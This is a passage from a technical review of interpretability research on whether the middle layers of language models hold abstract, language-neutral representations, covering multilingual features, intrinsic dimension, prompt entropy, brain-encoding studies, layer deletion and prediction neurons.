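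Their 4-layer models did not show this pattern, and all layers had similar scores. The researchers take this as a sign that the pattern requires a minimum model size. But the small models also learned from simple children's stories rather than web text, so depth may not be the only cause.

The tokenizer often split Arabic words into small fragments, even though it was trained on equal amounts of all five languages, and layers up to the third recombined them. Where the tokenizer left words intact, features in the first layer sometimes already linked words with the same meaning in different languages. Shared features may therefore appear late partly because of how tokenizers split words.

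Counting language-specific neurons by their activity can also mislead. Yin, Gu and Shen (2025), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, applied Tang's measure to Llama-3.1-8B and five programming languages, then switched off the neurons it picked out for each language. Without its "Java" neurons, the model solved slightly more Java problems (51.5%, up from 49.4%). It also got better at JavaScript without its "JavaScript" neurons, and removing the "Python" neurons hurt JavaScript far more than Python. Programming languages share so many words and constructions that activity alone is a poor guide to what a neuron does.

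Yin and colleagues therefore designed a score that multiplies a neuron's activation by how much a small change in that activation would affect the model's error. Switching off the neurons chosen this way sharply reduced performance in the intended language and had little effect on other languages.

### Code, arithmetic and invented rules

The same study looked for "concept layers" that represent what a program does regardless of the language it is written in. At each layer of Llama-3.1-8B and of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a model specialised in code, it measured how much the representation changes when a program's wording and syntax change, and how well a probe can recover fine details of the syntax. Both were lowest in the middle layers. Together, these results are more informative than high similarity alone, because they suggest that the middle layers drop some of the syntax.

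In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) used short sequences that follow the same pattern but share no words. For the pattern ABBA, one sequence might be "cat dog dog cat" and another "oil pig pig oil". They trained a probe to recognise the pattern in one vocabulary and tested it on the other. Its accuracy rose in the middle layers, and a separate measure of how similarly the two vocabularies were arranged rose at similar depths.

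In the same layers, a second probe was less able to recover which word the model had just read. Zhang and colleagues see this as a shift from words to relations. But both probes read only what each layer adds to the residual stream. If a middle layer adds nothing new about "cat", the word could still be there from earlier layers. So the experiment is good evidence that the middle layers write information about the pattern, but it gives little reason to think the stream has lost the word.

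Shared representations are harder to demonstrate across prose, mathematics and code. Yuan and Su trained probes across these forms and also measured how well the overall arrangement of the vectors matches two patterns, one in which examples of the same concept lie close together and one in which examples in the same form do. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match.

| Model | Correlation with concept | Layer of peak (relative depth) | Correlation with form | Best probing accuracy (chance: 5.6%) |
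|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.10 | 19 of 48 (0.40) | 0.43 | 32.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.13 | 21 of 36 (0.58) | 0.50 | 52.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.15 | 13 of 28 (0.46) | 0.49 | 59.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.20 | 8 of 32 (0.25) | 0.53 | 60.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.17 | 9 of 32 (0.28) | 0.53 | 53.9% |

The concept correlations are statistically significant but small. This is consistent with the probing results, because a probe needs only a few directions that separate the concepts, while the correlation depends on all the variation in the vectors, most of which follows form. The peaks also occur at widely different depths. In Mistral-7B, the peak is a quarter of the way up, which is in the middle only in the loose sense that it is away from both ends.

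Yuan and Su then isolated the ten directions in which the averages for the concepts differ most. When they replaced only the values along these directions with those from another form of the same concept, 90% to 96% of the model's top ten predictions stayed the same, compared with 44% to 56% when they replaced the whole vector. The high overlap is weak evidence on its own, because a patch that did nothing would score 100%. Two other results are stronger evidence: erasing the ten directions disrupted the output, and the directions also worked for concepts the researchers hadn't used to compute them.

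Whole-vector patches from English prose into mathematical notation preserved 65% to 73% of the top predictions, but patches into Python preserved only 16% to 22%. Yuan and Su suggest that the main divide is between describing something and giving a procedure for it. This may read too much into the numbers, because patches from English to Chinese prose preserved only 27% to 50%, less than patches into mathematics, although two natural languages should have more in common. A patch in a late layer also largely determines the output, so the score partly depends on whether the two forms would continue with similar tokens anyway. The preserved share fell steadily from the early layers to the late ones, so this test, unlike the correlations, doesn't show anything distinctive about the middle layers.

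Wu and colleagues tested an even wider range of inputs. In arithmetic, the vectors for "5+3" were closest to those for "five plus three", as expected from the matching words. They were also closer to "two plus six" than to expressions with a different value, which suggests that the model represents the sum. Exact translations were much closer to each other than other pairs were in the early-middle layers, but this difference almost vanished by the final layers. In models that also accept images or sound, pictures were closer to their own captions than to other captions, and recordings were closer to their own labels.

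They also intervened in the model by shifting the vector after the plus sign in "4=1+3" from "three" towards "two", using a direction taken from English sentences. At the best intervention strength, the model wrote the smaller number and then made up the difference in over 90% of cases, as in "4=1+2+1". So the English direction affected the calculation as well as the next word. However, they made this change at layer 25 in Llama-3 and layer 30 in Llama-2, and the versions they mainly studied have 32 layers, so the result concerns what the two formats share close to the top.

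### Is the shared space really English?

*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) presents the strongest challenge to a neutral concept space. Earlier experiments had mostly asked for single words, so Schut et al. had four open models write whole sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. They then applied the logit lens to the earlier layers to check whether each word's English equivalent appeared there. When Llama-3.1-70B continued a French sentence about a boat, the words for water, lake and sun first appeared in English, but "du" and "le" did not.

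For Mandarin, the share of words that passed through English in this way was 71% in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B. The share was highest for nouns and verbs, while in Llama and Aya most grammatical words did not pass through English. Of the four models, only Aya officially supports Mandarin, so part of the difference may reflect how well each model handles Mandarin.

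Schut and colleagues also tried to steer the models towards a topic, such as animals, by adding a vector computed from example sentences. Vectors from English sentences generally worked best, even better than vectors from the language the model was writing in. They argue that the language of the examples shouldn't matter if the space is universal, and conclude that the models make their key choices in a space close to English.

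Experiments on models with other mixes of training languages suggest that a shared middle doesn't require English. Baichuan-2 leans towards Chinese, and BLOOM towards no language in particular. Harrasse and colleagues trained another 12-layer model on equal parts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English. The multilingual score again rose and fell, peaking in layers 5 and 6 (relative depth 0.42 to 0.5). They call the shared space "a fundamental architectural property", which is a lot to conclude from one small model, but the result is enough to show that a shared middle can form without English.

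English can still have a special role in models trained mostly on English. In the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the multilingual features for largeness promoted the English words "large" and "big" more strongly than their equivalents in other languages. Other languages relied more on extra features for saying a particular word in a particular language. Anthropic's researchers concluded that the features are truly multilingual, with English as the default output. Harrasse and colleagues similarly found that the dominant language in their own models needed fewer features of its own to identify it.

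This offers another way to read the lens results. Suppose the vector in a middle layer is $h = s\,c + r$, where $c$ is a direction for the concept of a flower, $s$ is its strength, and $r$ is everything else and favours neither language. Suppose also that the unembedding vectors for "flower" and "花" contain different amounts of $c$, namely $\alpha_{\text{en}}$ and $\alpha_{\text{zh}}$. If $c$ has length 1 and the rest of the two token vectors has no effect, the lens gives

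$$\frac{p_{\text{flower}}}{p_{\text{花}}} = e^{\,s(\alpha_{\text{en}} - \alpha_{\text{zh}})}$$

If the exponent is 3, English gets about 20 times the probability. Yet $h$ contains nothing specifically English, and it could be the same for a French, German or Chinese prompt. The imbalance is entirely in the output vocabulary. Wendler and colleagues proposed much the same explanation, that English tokens lie closer to the concepts because the model had seen much more English.

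The steering results are harder to explain away, because they don't depend on the lens. A model trained mostly on English may extract a cleaner version of the concept from English sentences, just as averaging over languages gave Dumas and colleagues a cleaner one. English also doesn't always have an advantage. When Wu and colleagues steered the sentiment of Spanish and Chinese text with the difference between "good" and "bad", the English pair worked only about as well as the pair in the text's own language.

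Schut's group also found some separation of content and language. When they blended the vectors for a question about a capital city in two languages, the accuracy of the answers stayed between the accuracies for the two languages, as one would expect if the vector were the sum of a part for the fact and a part for the language. The blended vectors were more likely to produce an answer in English, which again fits a default output language. But the steering vectors for one topic differed somewhat depending on the language they came from, so only part of the vector is shared.

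Sharing representations also doesn't guarantee equal performance across languages, since a model may convert some languages into and out of the shared representations poorly. Sun, Huang and colleagues point out in *Bridging the Language Gap* that a model can answer a question in English that requires several facts, but fail on the same question in another language. Harrasse and colleagues traced such failures in their own models to fragmented words at the input, weak clusters in the middle layers and weak language-specific features near the output.

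A lean towards English makes the middle layers less abstract if abstraction means distance from the tokens, because the vectors lie closer to English words than they need to. If abstraction means invariance, the lean doesn't matter as long as the same meaning produces the same representation in every language. The evidence so far suggests that most of the lean comes from shared representations lying closer to English words than to other languages' words, rather than from representations specific to English.

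The bias toward English would be more serious if it also affected which meanings the model keeps apart. French distinguishes "savoir" (to know a fact) from "connaître" (to know a person or place), whereas English uses "know" for both. If the middle layers merged the two when the model reads French, the shared space would lack a distinction because English lacks it, and translations of simple nouns like "book" and "lemon" would not reveal this. Wendler and colleagues suggested, as future work, experiments on words that cover two concepts in one language but not in another.

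## Do other measurements also single out the middle layers?

Comparing translations tests only whether a model represents one meaning the same way in two languages. If the middle layers hold abstract representations more generally, there should be signs of it even when the model processes only English text. Researchers have looked for these signs in the geometry of the vectors, in how useful each layer's vectors are for other tasks, and in how well they predict people's brain activity. Most of the results single out layers away from both ends, but not always the same layers, and two of the measurements appear to contradict each other.

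### A peak in intrinsic dimension

A mountain road winds through three-dimensional space, but its intrinsic dimension is one, because the distance from its start is enough to specify a position on it. Similarly, a vector in Llama-3-8B has 4,096 numbers, but the vectors it computes from real text vary in far fewer independent ways.

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, estimated this number from the distances between neighbouring vectors. In $d$ dimensions, the number of points within a radius $r$ grows like $r^d$, so taking in twice as many neighbours means increasing the radius by a factor of $2^{1/d}$. If $r_k$ is the distance to the $k$-th nearest neighbour, then approximately

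$$d \approx \frac{\log 2}{\log\left(r_{2k}/r_k\right)}$$

For points on a flat sheet, the ratio $r_{2k}/r_k$ is about 1.41, which gives a dimension of 2, while a ratio of 1.035 gives 20. The full estimator, GRIDE, finds the dimension $d$ that best fits the ratios for all points together. With a very small $k$ it mostly measures noise, and with a very large $k$ the curvature of the surface distorts the result. The researchers therefore chose values of $k$ where the estimate was stable, usually around 32.

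They applied GRIDE to five models with 32 layers each: OPT-6.7B, Llama-3-8B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B and Mistral-7B. The inputs were 20-token sequences from novels, Wikipedia and the Pile, a mixed collection of text. Each estimate used 10,000 sequences, each represented by its last token's vector. The intrinsic dimension was in the tens, and every model had a phase in which it was clearly higher than elsewhere. In four models this phase began at about layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20 (relative depth 0.2 to 0.63). In OPT it lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23 (0.53 to 0.72).

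All five models also had a second peak near the end. It was usually lower than the first, but in OLMo the two were equally high, so the measure doesn't single out the middle layers in that model. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) found the same mid-layer peak using 100-word sequences and a simpler estimator, and some models again had a late peak. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) found that in each of six smaller models the dimension rose, peaked at about 19 to 22, and then fell, whether the vectors had 768 numbers or 2,048.

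The peak isn't a by-product of the architecture. Untrained models didn't have it, it grew during training, and it largely disappeared when the researchers shuffled the words of the text. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues trained probes on each layer to find out what the model does at the peak. Some probes tested for surface facts, such as the length of a sentence or which words it contained. Others tested for two swapped words, two clauses in an implausible order, or a noun or verb that made no sense in context.

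Accuracy on the surface facts fell as the dimension rose. Accuracy on grammar and meaning reached roughly its maximum within the peak and stayed there for the remaining layers, as did accuracy on two practical tasks, judging film reviews as positive or negative and spotting toxic comments. So this information first becomes fully available at the peak, and later layers hold it too. The main difference is that the words themselves are harder to recover at the peak than in later layers, where accuracy on word content tended to rise again.

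The researchers also asked whether different models arrange texts in the same way. For each text, they found its nearest neighbour in one layer of model A, then looked up how near that neighbour was in a layer of model B. If $\bar{r}$ is the average rank of these neighbours in B, where the nearest text has rank 1, the "information imbalance" over $N$ texts is

$$\Delta(A \to B) = \frac{2\,\bar{r}}{N}$$

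A value near 0 means neighbours in A are also neighbours in B, and a value near 1 means neighbours in A don't predict neighbours in B. Low values were more common when one model's peak layers were compared with another's, although they also occurred elsewhere. This suggests that the peak layers represent something about the text rather than a quirk of one network. But these models learned from similar web text, so their agreement doesn't show that the shared arrangement is abstract.

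Models with an earlier peak also predicted text better. Over 15 combinations of model and text collection, the rank correlation between the layer where the peak began and the prediction error was 0.65 ($p = 0.01$). The height of the peak correlated less strongly with the error (−0.46, $p = 0.09$). Cheng, Doimo and colleagues suggest that a model which finishes analysing its input early has more layers left for refining its prediction. That is plausible, but the 15 combinations include only five models. OPT has by far the latest peak and is the oldest of the five, so much of the correlation may arise because OPT is a weaker model for other reasons.

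### Which layer's vectors are most useful elsewhere?

A more direct way to compare layers is to use their vectors for tasks the model wasn't trained on. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested this on 32 English tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark. In ten of them, a simple classifier sorted texts, for example by what a bank customer wants. The rest involved rating how similar two sentences are (nine tasks), grouping texts by topic (six), ranking search results or similar questions (four), and recognising pairs with the same meaning (three). The language model stayed fixed, so differences in score came from the layer.

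In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average gain was between 2% and 16%, and the best layer was often around the middle. An earlier paper, *Does Representation Matter?* (2024), found gains of at least 2% in three smaller or adapted models. The smallest gains could be due to chance, because the best of many layers will usually beat any one fixed layer by a little, even if all are equally good. The last layer is also a weak baseline, since its vector has to produce scores for the next token.

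To explain the gains, Skean and colleagues measured how evenly the token vectors from one text spread over the available directions in a layer. They first found the directions along which the vectors are largest. If $p_j$ is the share of the total squared length along direction $j$, the "prompt entropy" is $H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$, the same formula that Yuan and Su applied to forms. It is 0 if all the vectors lie along one line and highest if they fill all directions equally. In Pythia-410M, prompt entropy dropped sharply in the middle layers, and the drop deepened over training and in larger Pythia models. The researchers interpret the drop as compression, in which the model keeps relevant information and discards noise. They also averaged each text's vectors into one and computed a "dataset entropy" from these averages, which measures how well a layer keeps different texts apart.

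"Layer by Layer" also measured invariance, but only to typing errors. It split words, swapped letters and substituted neighbouring keys, then checked whether two corrupted versions of a text still had similar vectors. A layer could pass this test even if it gave paraphrases very different vectors. On one of the measures, LiDAR, higher values mean stronger invariance, but in Pythia-410M the values were lowest in the middle layers, and layers with lower values did better on the tasks.

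Intermediate layers beat the last layer in every architecture, although the architectures differed in entropy. BERT, which reads a whole text at once rather than from left to right, kept its entropy high throughout. Mamba, a language model that isn't a transformer, had a much flatter entropy curve than Pythia. The advantage of intermediate layers therefore can't depend on a deep drop in entropy. Skean and colleagues attribute the drop to left-to-right training. They also found that a version of Qwen 2.5 with extra training in mathematics and step-by-step reasoning had higher entropy than the original, so low entropy is probably not a sign of better reasoning.

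Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, question whether the middle layers represent meaning best. They studied Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two models trained to produce text vectors. Their main test used groups of three sentences, such as "A black raven chases a cat", "A cat flees from a raven with black feathers" and "A black cat chases a raven". The first two sentences mean the same thing, but the third shares more words with the first. A layer succeeds if its vectors for the first two are closer to each other than either is to its vector for the third.

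With vectors averaged over all tokens, success often dipped in the middle layers and recovered above them. A probe for the current token also did worst at around half depth. These layers were poor at capturing meaning too, so their low token recovery counts as abstraction only if the standard is distance from the tokens. On the benchmark Skean and colleagues used, scores for classification, retrieval and sentence similarity rose, dipped at a relative depth of 0.4 to 0.6, and recovered. They were usually highest in the last few layers, but not consistently in the very last one. Ranking scores were nearly the same at every depth, and grouping texts generally worked better in higher layers.

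The two studies agree that the last layer is often not the best, but they disagree about the middle, perhaps partly because their models differ in age and training. The plateau that Cheng, Doimo and colleagues found fits either result, since it begins in the middle and continues into later layers. Usefulness on other tasks is therefore much better evidence that the last layer is not the best than that a middle layer is.

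### Predicting brain activity from each layer

Some researchers have compared language models with the human brain. A person listens to stories while functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity, in tens of thousands of small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. The researchers run a transcript of the stories through a language model and save each layer's vectors. For each layer, they fit a linear formula, called an encoding model, that predicts each voxel's activity from that layer's vectors, allowing for the few seconds by which blood flow lags behind neural activity. The layer's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity for stories not used in the fitting.

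Cheng and Antonello (2024, *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*) used fMRI recordings of three people who had each listened to about 20 hours of English podcasts. The layer that best predicted the recordings was layer 17 of 24 in OPT-1.3b (relative depth 0.71) and layer 13 of 32 in Pythia-6.9B (0.41). In Pythia, intrinsic dimension also peaked at layer 13. In OPT-1.3b, the next-token error, measured with a tuned lens, began to fall steeply at layer 17.

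From this, Cheng and Antonello proposed that the model works in two phases. It first builds up a rich description of the text, which raises both the dimension and the match with the brain. It then turns that description into a prediction of the next token, which lowers both. The switch was sharp in OPT and more gradual in Pythia. The match with the brain falls in the later layers even though the lens's predictions improve all the way to the last one. This is evidence against an earlier explanation, that the models resemble the brain because brains also constantly predict the next word. If that were the reason, the last layer should match the brain best.

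A larger follow-up, *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello, 2026), supports most of this. It tested six language models and three speech models, and added recordings from electrodes on the brains of nine people who heard a 30-minute podcast. The best layer of each language model lay between 0.4 and 0.7 of its depth. Across all models, intrinsic dimension correlated with the brain score at 0.72 for fMRI and 0.43 for the electrodes. In a statistical model of the fMRI scores that included both intrinsic dimension and next-token error, next-token error had essentially no effect. One exception to the pattern was Pythia-160m, where the fMRI correlation was only 0.33 and not statistically significant.

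High dimension alone doesn't produce a good match with brain activity. When Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello replaced the model's vectors with random ones of increasing dimension, the fMRI score levelled off at about 0.04, while the best model layers exceeded 0.1 with a lower dimension. They also trained one layer of a speech model on fMRI data, which raised both its intrinsic dimension and the amount of information about meaning that a probe could extract. This suggests that learning about meaning raises both the dimension and the brain score.

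The layer that best predicts brain activity isn't always in the high-dimensional phase. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) reports that when people look at pictures, the layer whose vectors for the pictures' captions best predict their brain activity comes after that phase.

López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 recent fMRI studies, 22 of which used encoding models, and concluded that they support an advantage for intermediate layers. They also describe Lin and colleagues' finding that longer vectors by themselves raise the brain-alignment score. After the researchers corrected for length, larger models no longer matched the brain better than smaller ones. This is a serious problem for comparing models but less of a problem for comparing layers, because all layers of one model have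 vectors of the same length.

*Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (Ryskina, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing invariance. The researchers used recordings of 17 people who saw 180 concepts, each as a sentence, a cloud of related words and a picture. They looked for voxels that responded to a concept similarly in all three formats, and found that 15 models predicted activity better in those voxels, even in regions that respond little to language. However, the concept word was on the screen in every format, including next to the picture, so some of the consistency may be a response to the word. They also reported only the best layer for each model, so they didn't test whether that layer is in the middle.

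A good match to the brain is weak evidence of abstraction because the brain also represents concrete things, and a linear formula can use anything in the vectors that correlates with the recorded activity. Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello found that language models, which had never processed sound, predicted some voxels near the primary auditory cortex, a region that handles basic features of sound, fairly well, with correlations above 0.2. The middle layers had no special advantage in predicting these voxels.

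Slow measurements may also favour some layers over others. The fMRI signal is spread over several seconds, so features that stay active for a whole sentence should predict it better than features that change with every word. But a feature can persist without being abstract, as the feature for Hebrew text does. The correlation was weaker for electrodes, which record much faster changes. That fits this explanation, though the electrode recordings were also far shorter. Inferring abstraction from a good match also requires independent evidence of what the matching brain regions represent, and researchers still disagree about that.

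### How can the middle both expand and compress?

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues describe the middle layers as an expansion, while Skean and colleagues describe them as a compression, but the two groups measured different things. The first group measured intrinsic dimension, which is calculated by taking one vector from each of many texts and looking at the distances between close neighbours. Skean and colleagues measured prompt entropy, which depends on how the total squared length of all the vectors within one text is divided among directions.

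Suppose a text has 101 tokens whose vectors are all at right angles to one another. In an early layer, every vector has length 10. In a middle layer, the first token's vector has length 1,000 and the others still have length 10, so the first token makes up 1,000,000 of the total squared length of 1,010,000, or 99%. Suppose also that the last-token vectors of 10,000 such texts vary in 10 independent ways in the early layer and 20 in the middle one.

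| | Early layer | Middle layer |
|---|---|---|
| First token's share of squared length | 1% | 99% |
| Prompt entropy (natural logarithm) | 4.6 | 0.10 |
| Equivalent number of equally used directions, $e^H$ | 101 | 1.1 |
| Ratio of distances to 64th and 32nd neighbour | 1.07 | 1.035 |
| Intrinsic dimension across texts | 10 | 20 |

Measured by entropy, the layer has collapsed to almost a single direction, but its intrinsic dimension has doubled. Both results are correct, because the first token's vector dominates the entropy but doesn't affect the intrinsic dimension, which is computed only from last tokens.

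Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, found that something very similar happens in real models. The first token, usually a marker for the start of the text, gets a vector hundreds or thousands of times longer than the others. They proved that this forces the entropy down. If $M$ is the squared length of the first vector and $R$ is the sum of the squared lengths of the rest, the largest share $p_1$ is at least $M/(M+R)$. When they stopped the first layer's MLP from adding to this token in Llama-3-8B, entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. Other models gave similar results, though some needed the same change in several layers.

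This undermines the idea that low entropy is evidence that a model condenses a text to its gist. The first position can attend only to itself, so if it always holds the same marker, its vector is the same for every text and carries no information about any of them. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues still identify a distinct phase at relative depths of about 0.2 to 0.85, where many attention heads attend mostly to the first token and so move little information between the others. But they also write that the few dominant directions preserve high-level context, which is hard to reconcile with their explanation of where the main direction comes from.

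Other reports of compression need the same caution. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) found that effective rank and participation ratio were lowest in the middle layers of all eight models tested, and interpreted this as the model distilling its input into "abstract, compact signals". But both measures also fall when a single direction dominates. In *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026), an ordinary model's entropy dropped to near zero in the middle layers, but a design with narrower middle layers avoided this collapse.

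Intrinsic dimension and the participation ratio can give different results even for the same vectors. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along direction $i$, the participation ratio is $(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2 / \sum_i \lambda_i^2$. With a variance of 10,000 in one direction and 1 in each of twenty others, the ratio is 1.004, even though the points vary in 21 independent directions. Cheng and Antonello computed both measures from last-token vectors in Pythia-6.9B. Layers with a higher intrinsic dimension predicted brain activity better (a correlation of 0.90), but the participation ratio was almost uncorrelated with how well a layer predicted it (−0.05).

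The apparent conflict occurs within the same models and mostly the same layers. The studies of intrinsic dimension and of the long first vector both include Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3-8B, and Skean and colleagues also measured entropy in Llama-3-8B. Intrinsic dimension is high at relative depths of about 0.2 to 0.63 in four of the five models, and entropy is typically low from about 0.2 to 0.85. Where these ranges overlap, the same layer is expanded by one measure and compressed by the other.

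The boundaries don't match everywhere, however. In Llama-3-8B, the first token's vector is very long in almost every layer, so entropy is low well before the intrinsic dimension begins to rise at around layer 6 or 7. Rizwan and colleagues also found a mid-depth dip in meaning-related scores in a model whose entropy hardly changed with depth. Low entropy is therefore a poor guide to where a model is most abstract. Intrinsic dimension is a better guide because it rises as information about grammar and meaning becomes available, but it is only a count, so it doesn't show what the extra dimensions represent or whether more of them means more features.

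## How do the last layers turn an abstract state into one particular token?

The model has to output one token from a list of tens of thousands. A vector that represents largeness fits "large", "big" and the French "grand", so the choice between them must depend on something else.

### Why a concept doesn't settle the word

Imagine a model whose residual stream has only three coordinates: one for size (positive for large, negative for small), one for English and one for French. Its vocabulary has three tokens, with these rows in the unembedding matrix:

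$$u_{\text{large}} = (2, 2, 0), \quad u_{\text{grand}} = (2, 0, 2), \quad u_{\text{small}} = (-2, 2, 0)$$

Each token's score is the dot product of its row with the final vector. This example leaves out the rescaling that real models apply first. Suppose the vector is (1.5, 0.2, 0), which strongly represents "large" and slightly favours English. The scores are 3.4 for "large", 3.0 for "grand" and −2.6 for "small", and the softmax turns them into the probabilities in the top row of this table. The other rows show what happens if a later layer changes one coordinate.

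| Change | Vector | "large" | "grand" | "small" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1.5, 0.2, 0) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Double the size coordinate | (3, 0.2, 0) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Add 1.5 to French | (1.5, 0.2, 1.5) | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.00 |
| Subtract 1 from English | (1.5, −0.8, 0) | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.00 |

Doubling the size coordinate makes no difference to the choice between "large" and "grand". Both rows contain the same amount of size, so it cancels out of the difference between their scores:

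$$z_{\text{large}} - z_{\text{grand}} = (u_{\text{large}} - u_{\text{grand}}) \cdot h = 2h_{\text{English}} - 2h_{\text{French}}$$

The concept rules out "small", but only the language coordinates can distinguish "large" from "grand". The model can reach "grand" by raising the French coordinate or by lowering the English one. Lowering the English coordinate reduces the score of "large" without changing the score of "grand".

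In a real model the concept wouldn't cancel exactly, and a model trained mostly on English may favour "large" by default. The model also has to determine more than the language, such as whether the word is plural or starts with a capital letter. Some of this can happen before the last layers. Dumas and colleagues found that, in translation, the vector at the last position carries the output language before it carries the concept. The late layers may only have to move that information into directions that $W_U$ maps to tokens.

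### Four proposed stages

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, proposed that transformers go through four stages between input and output. They based this on models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters from the GPT-2, Pythia and Microsoft Phi families.

| Stage | Rough position | Proposed work | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | first few layers | joins pieces of words and names into units | attention goes mostly to nearby tokens |
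| Feature engineering | up to about halfway | builds features from the context | probes improve, while the logit lens shows little progress towards the output |
| Prediction ensembling | most of the second half | turns features into candidate next tokens | neurons that promote particular tokens appear |
| Residual sharpening | last few layers | removes leftover features and adjusts confidence | neurons that suppress particular tokens outnumber those that promote them |

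Detokenization partly undoes the splitting of text into tokens. In Pythia-2.8B, for example, an attention head in layer 2 moves information from the earlier tokens of a four-token word to its last token, which can then represent the whole word.

During feature engineering, the model computes what the text is about without yet selecting a next token. Lad and colleagues trained probes on a dataset that tests whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. In every model they tested, accuracy rose gradually, peaked around the middle layers and then declined. This is only modest support for the idea that the middle layers represent meaning best, because telling two senses of "bank" apart requires context but not much generality.

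The last two stages convert the abstract state into a token. In "ensembling", many components each slightly raise or lower the scores of certain tokens, and in "sharpening", the last layers clean up the result. But sharpening doesn't always make the model more confident. In some Pythia models, the logit lens probabilities became more spread out in the final layers.

Lad and colleagues present all this as a hypothesis and write that the boundaries are fuzzy and the stages can overlap. Their curves are averages over a million tokens, so a gradual change could hide sharp changes at different depths for different tokens.

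### Deleting and swapping layers

The hypothesis came from an experiment on four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. The researchers deleted one layer at a time, so that its input went straight to the next layer, or swapped two neighbouring layers. When they did this away from the first and last layers, 72% to 95% of the models' top predictions stayed the same without retraining. Swapping did less harm than deleting, and models with more layers were less affected.

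Deleting the first layer was catastrophic, leaving the model's probability spread over many tokens. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in Pythia, but GPT-2 mostly kept its predictions after the same swap. So only the first layer was indispensable in both families. Lad and colleagues note that the tuned lens study also found the first layers to be important, although that study replaced a layer's contribution with its average instead of removing it.

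Deleting a layer removes only what that layer adds, so a small effect doesn't show that the middle layers matter less. If eight middle layers each strengthen the representation of largeness, deleting any one of them leaves most of it in place. The middle layers could therefore hold the content the output depends on, even if deleting any one of them changes the output little.

*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) gives an example of such redundancy in a model whose MLPs include units built to act like logical operators. Switching these units off in a single deeper layer raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by only 1 to 6 points. Switching them off in all layers together raised the loss by 5.16 nats, compared with a total of about 3.5 when the increases from switching off each layer separately are added up. Most of the 5.16-nat increase wasn't specific to the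 logical units, because removing an equal number of ordinary units raised the loss by 4.63 nats.

Other components can also compensate for a deletion. In GPT-2, a well-studied circuit completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Certain attention heads copy "Mary" to the output. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes how, when researchers remove these heads, a backup head takes over some of the copying and other heads that normally suppress the name suppress it less. A small drop in performance therefore doesn't show that the removed part contributed little.

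Large damage from deleting a layer is also hard to interpret, because the later layers receive a vector unlike any in training and may fail for that reason alone. The middle layers also aren't always robust to deletion. *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models* (2026) found that in SmolLM2-135M, a small model with 30 layers, deleting layer 8 raised perplexity by about 2,400% and deleting layer 9 raised it by 378%, while deleting layer 17 slightly lowered it.

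Deleting layers therefore gives good evidence about which ones a model can do without, but little about what any of them represents. Another result from the swaps is more informative about that. In the first half of Pythia-1.4B and GPT-2 XL, an MLP moved one place earlier produced output quite similar to what the layer it replaced would have produced. In the second half, moved MLPs kept producing their own usual output, which was nearly at right angles to that of their neighbours. This suggests that neighbouring layers in the first half do overlapping work and that later layers are more specialised, as expected if they handle particular groups of tokens.

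### Neurons that raise or lower particular tokens

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) shows how to identify neurons that specialize in a small group of tokens from a model's weights. When an MLP neuron is active, it adds a fixed vector $w_{\text{out}}$, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. If no later layer interferes, the product $W_U w_{\text{out}}$ gives the vector's effect on the score of every token in the vocabulary. For most neurons, these effects roughly form a bell curve, but a few neurons strongly affect a small group of tokens and barely affect the rest.

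The skewness and kurtosis of a neuron's effects on token scores show whether it mainly raises or lowers the scores of a small group of tokens. Skewness is positive if the extreme values lie mostly on the high side, and kurtosis is high if a few values are very extreme. A bell curve has a skewness of 0 and a kurtosis of 3. A neuron that raised the scores of 50 tokens out of 50,000 by one point each and left the others unchanged would have a skewness of about 32 and a kurtosis of about 1,000. Gurnee and colleagues call neurons with high kurtosis and positive skewness prediction neurons. Suppression neurons, which lower the scores of a small group of tokens, have high kurtosis and negative skewness.

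The tokens in a group usually have something in common. Some groups consist of second-person pronouns, others of single digits, and one suppression neuron lowers the score of every whole number from 1700 to 2050, which are usually years when they appear in text. Such a neuron is much closer to the output than a feature for largeness is, but it still affects a whole class of tokens, so choosing one token takes several of these neurons.

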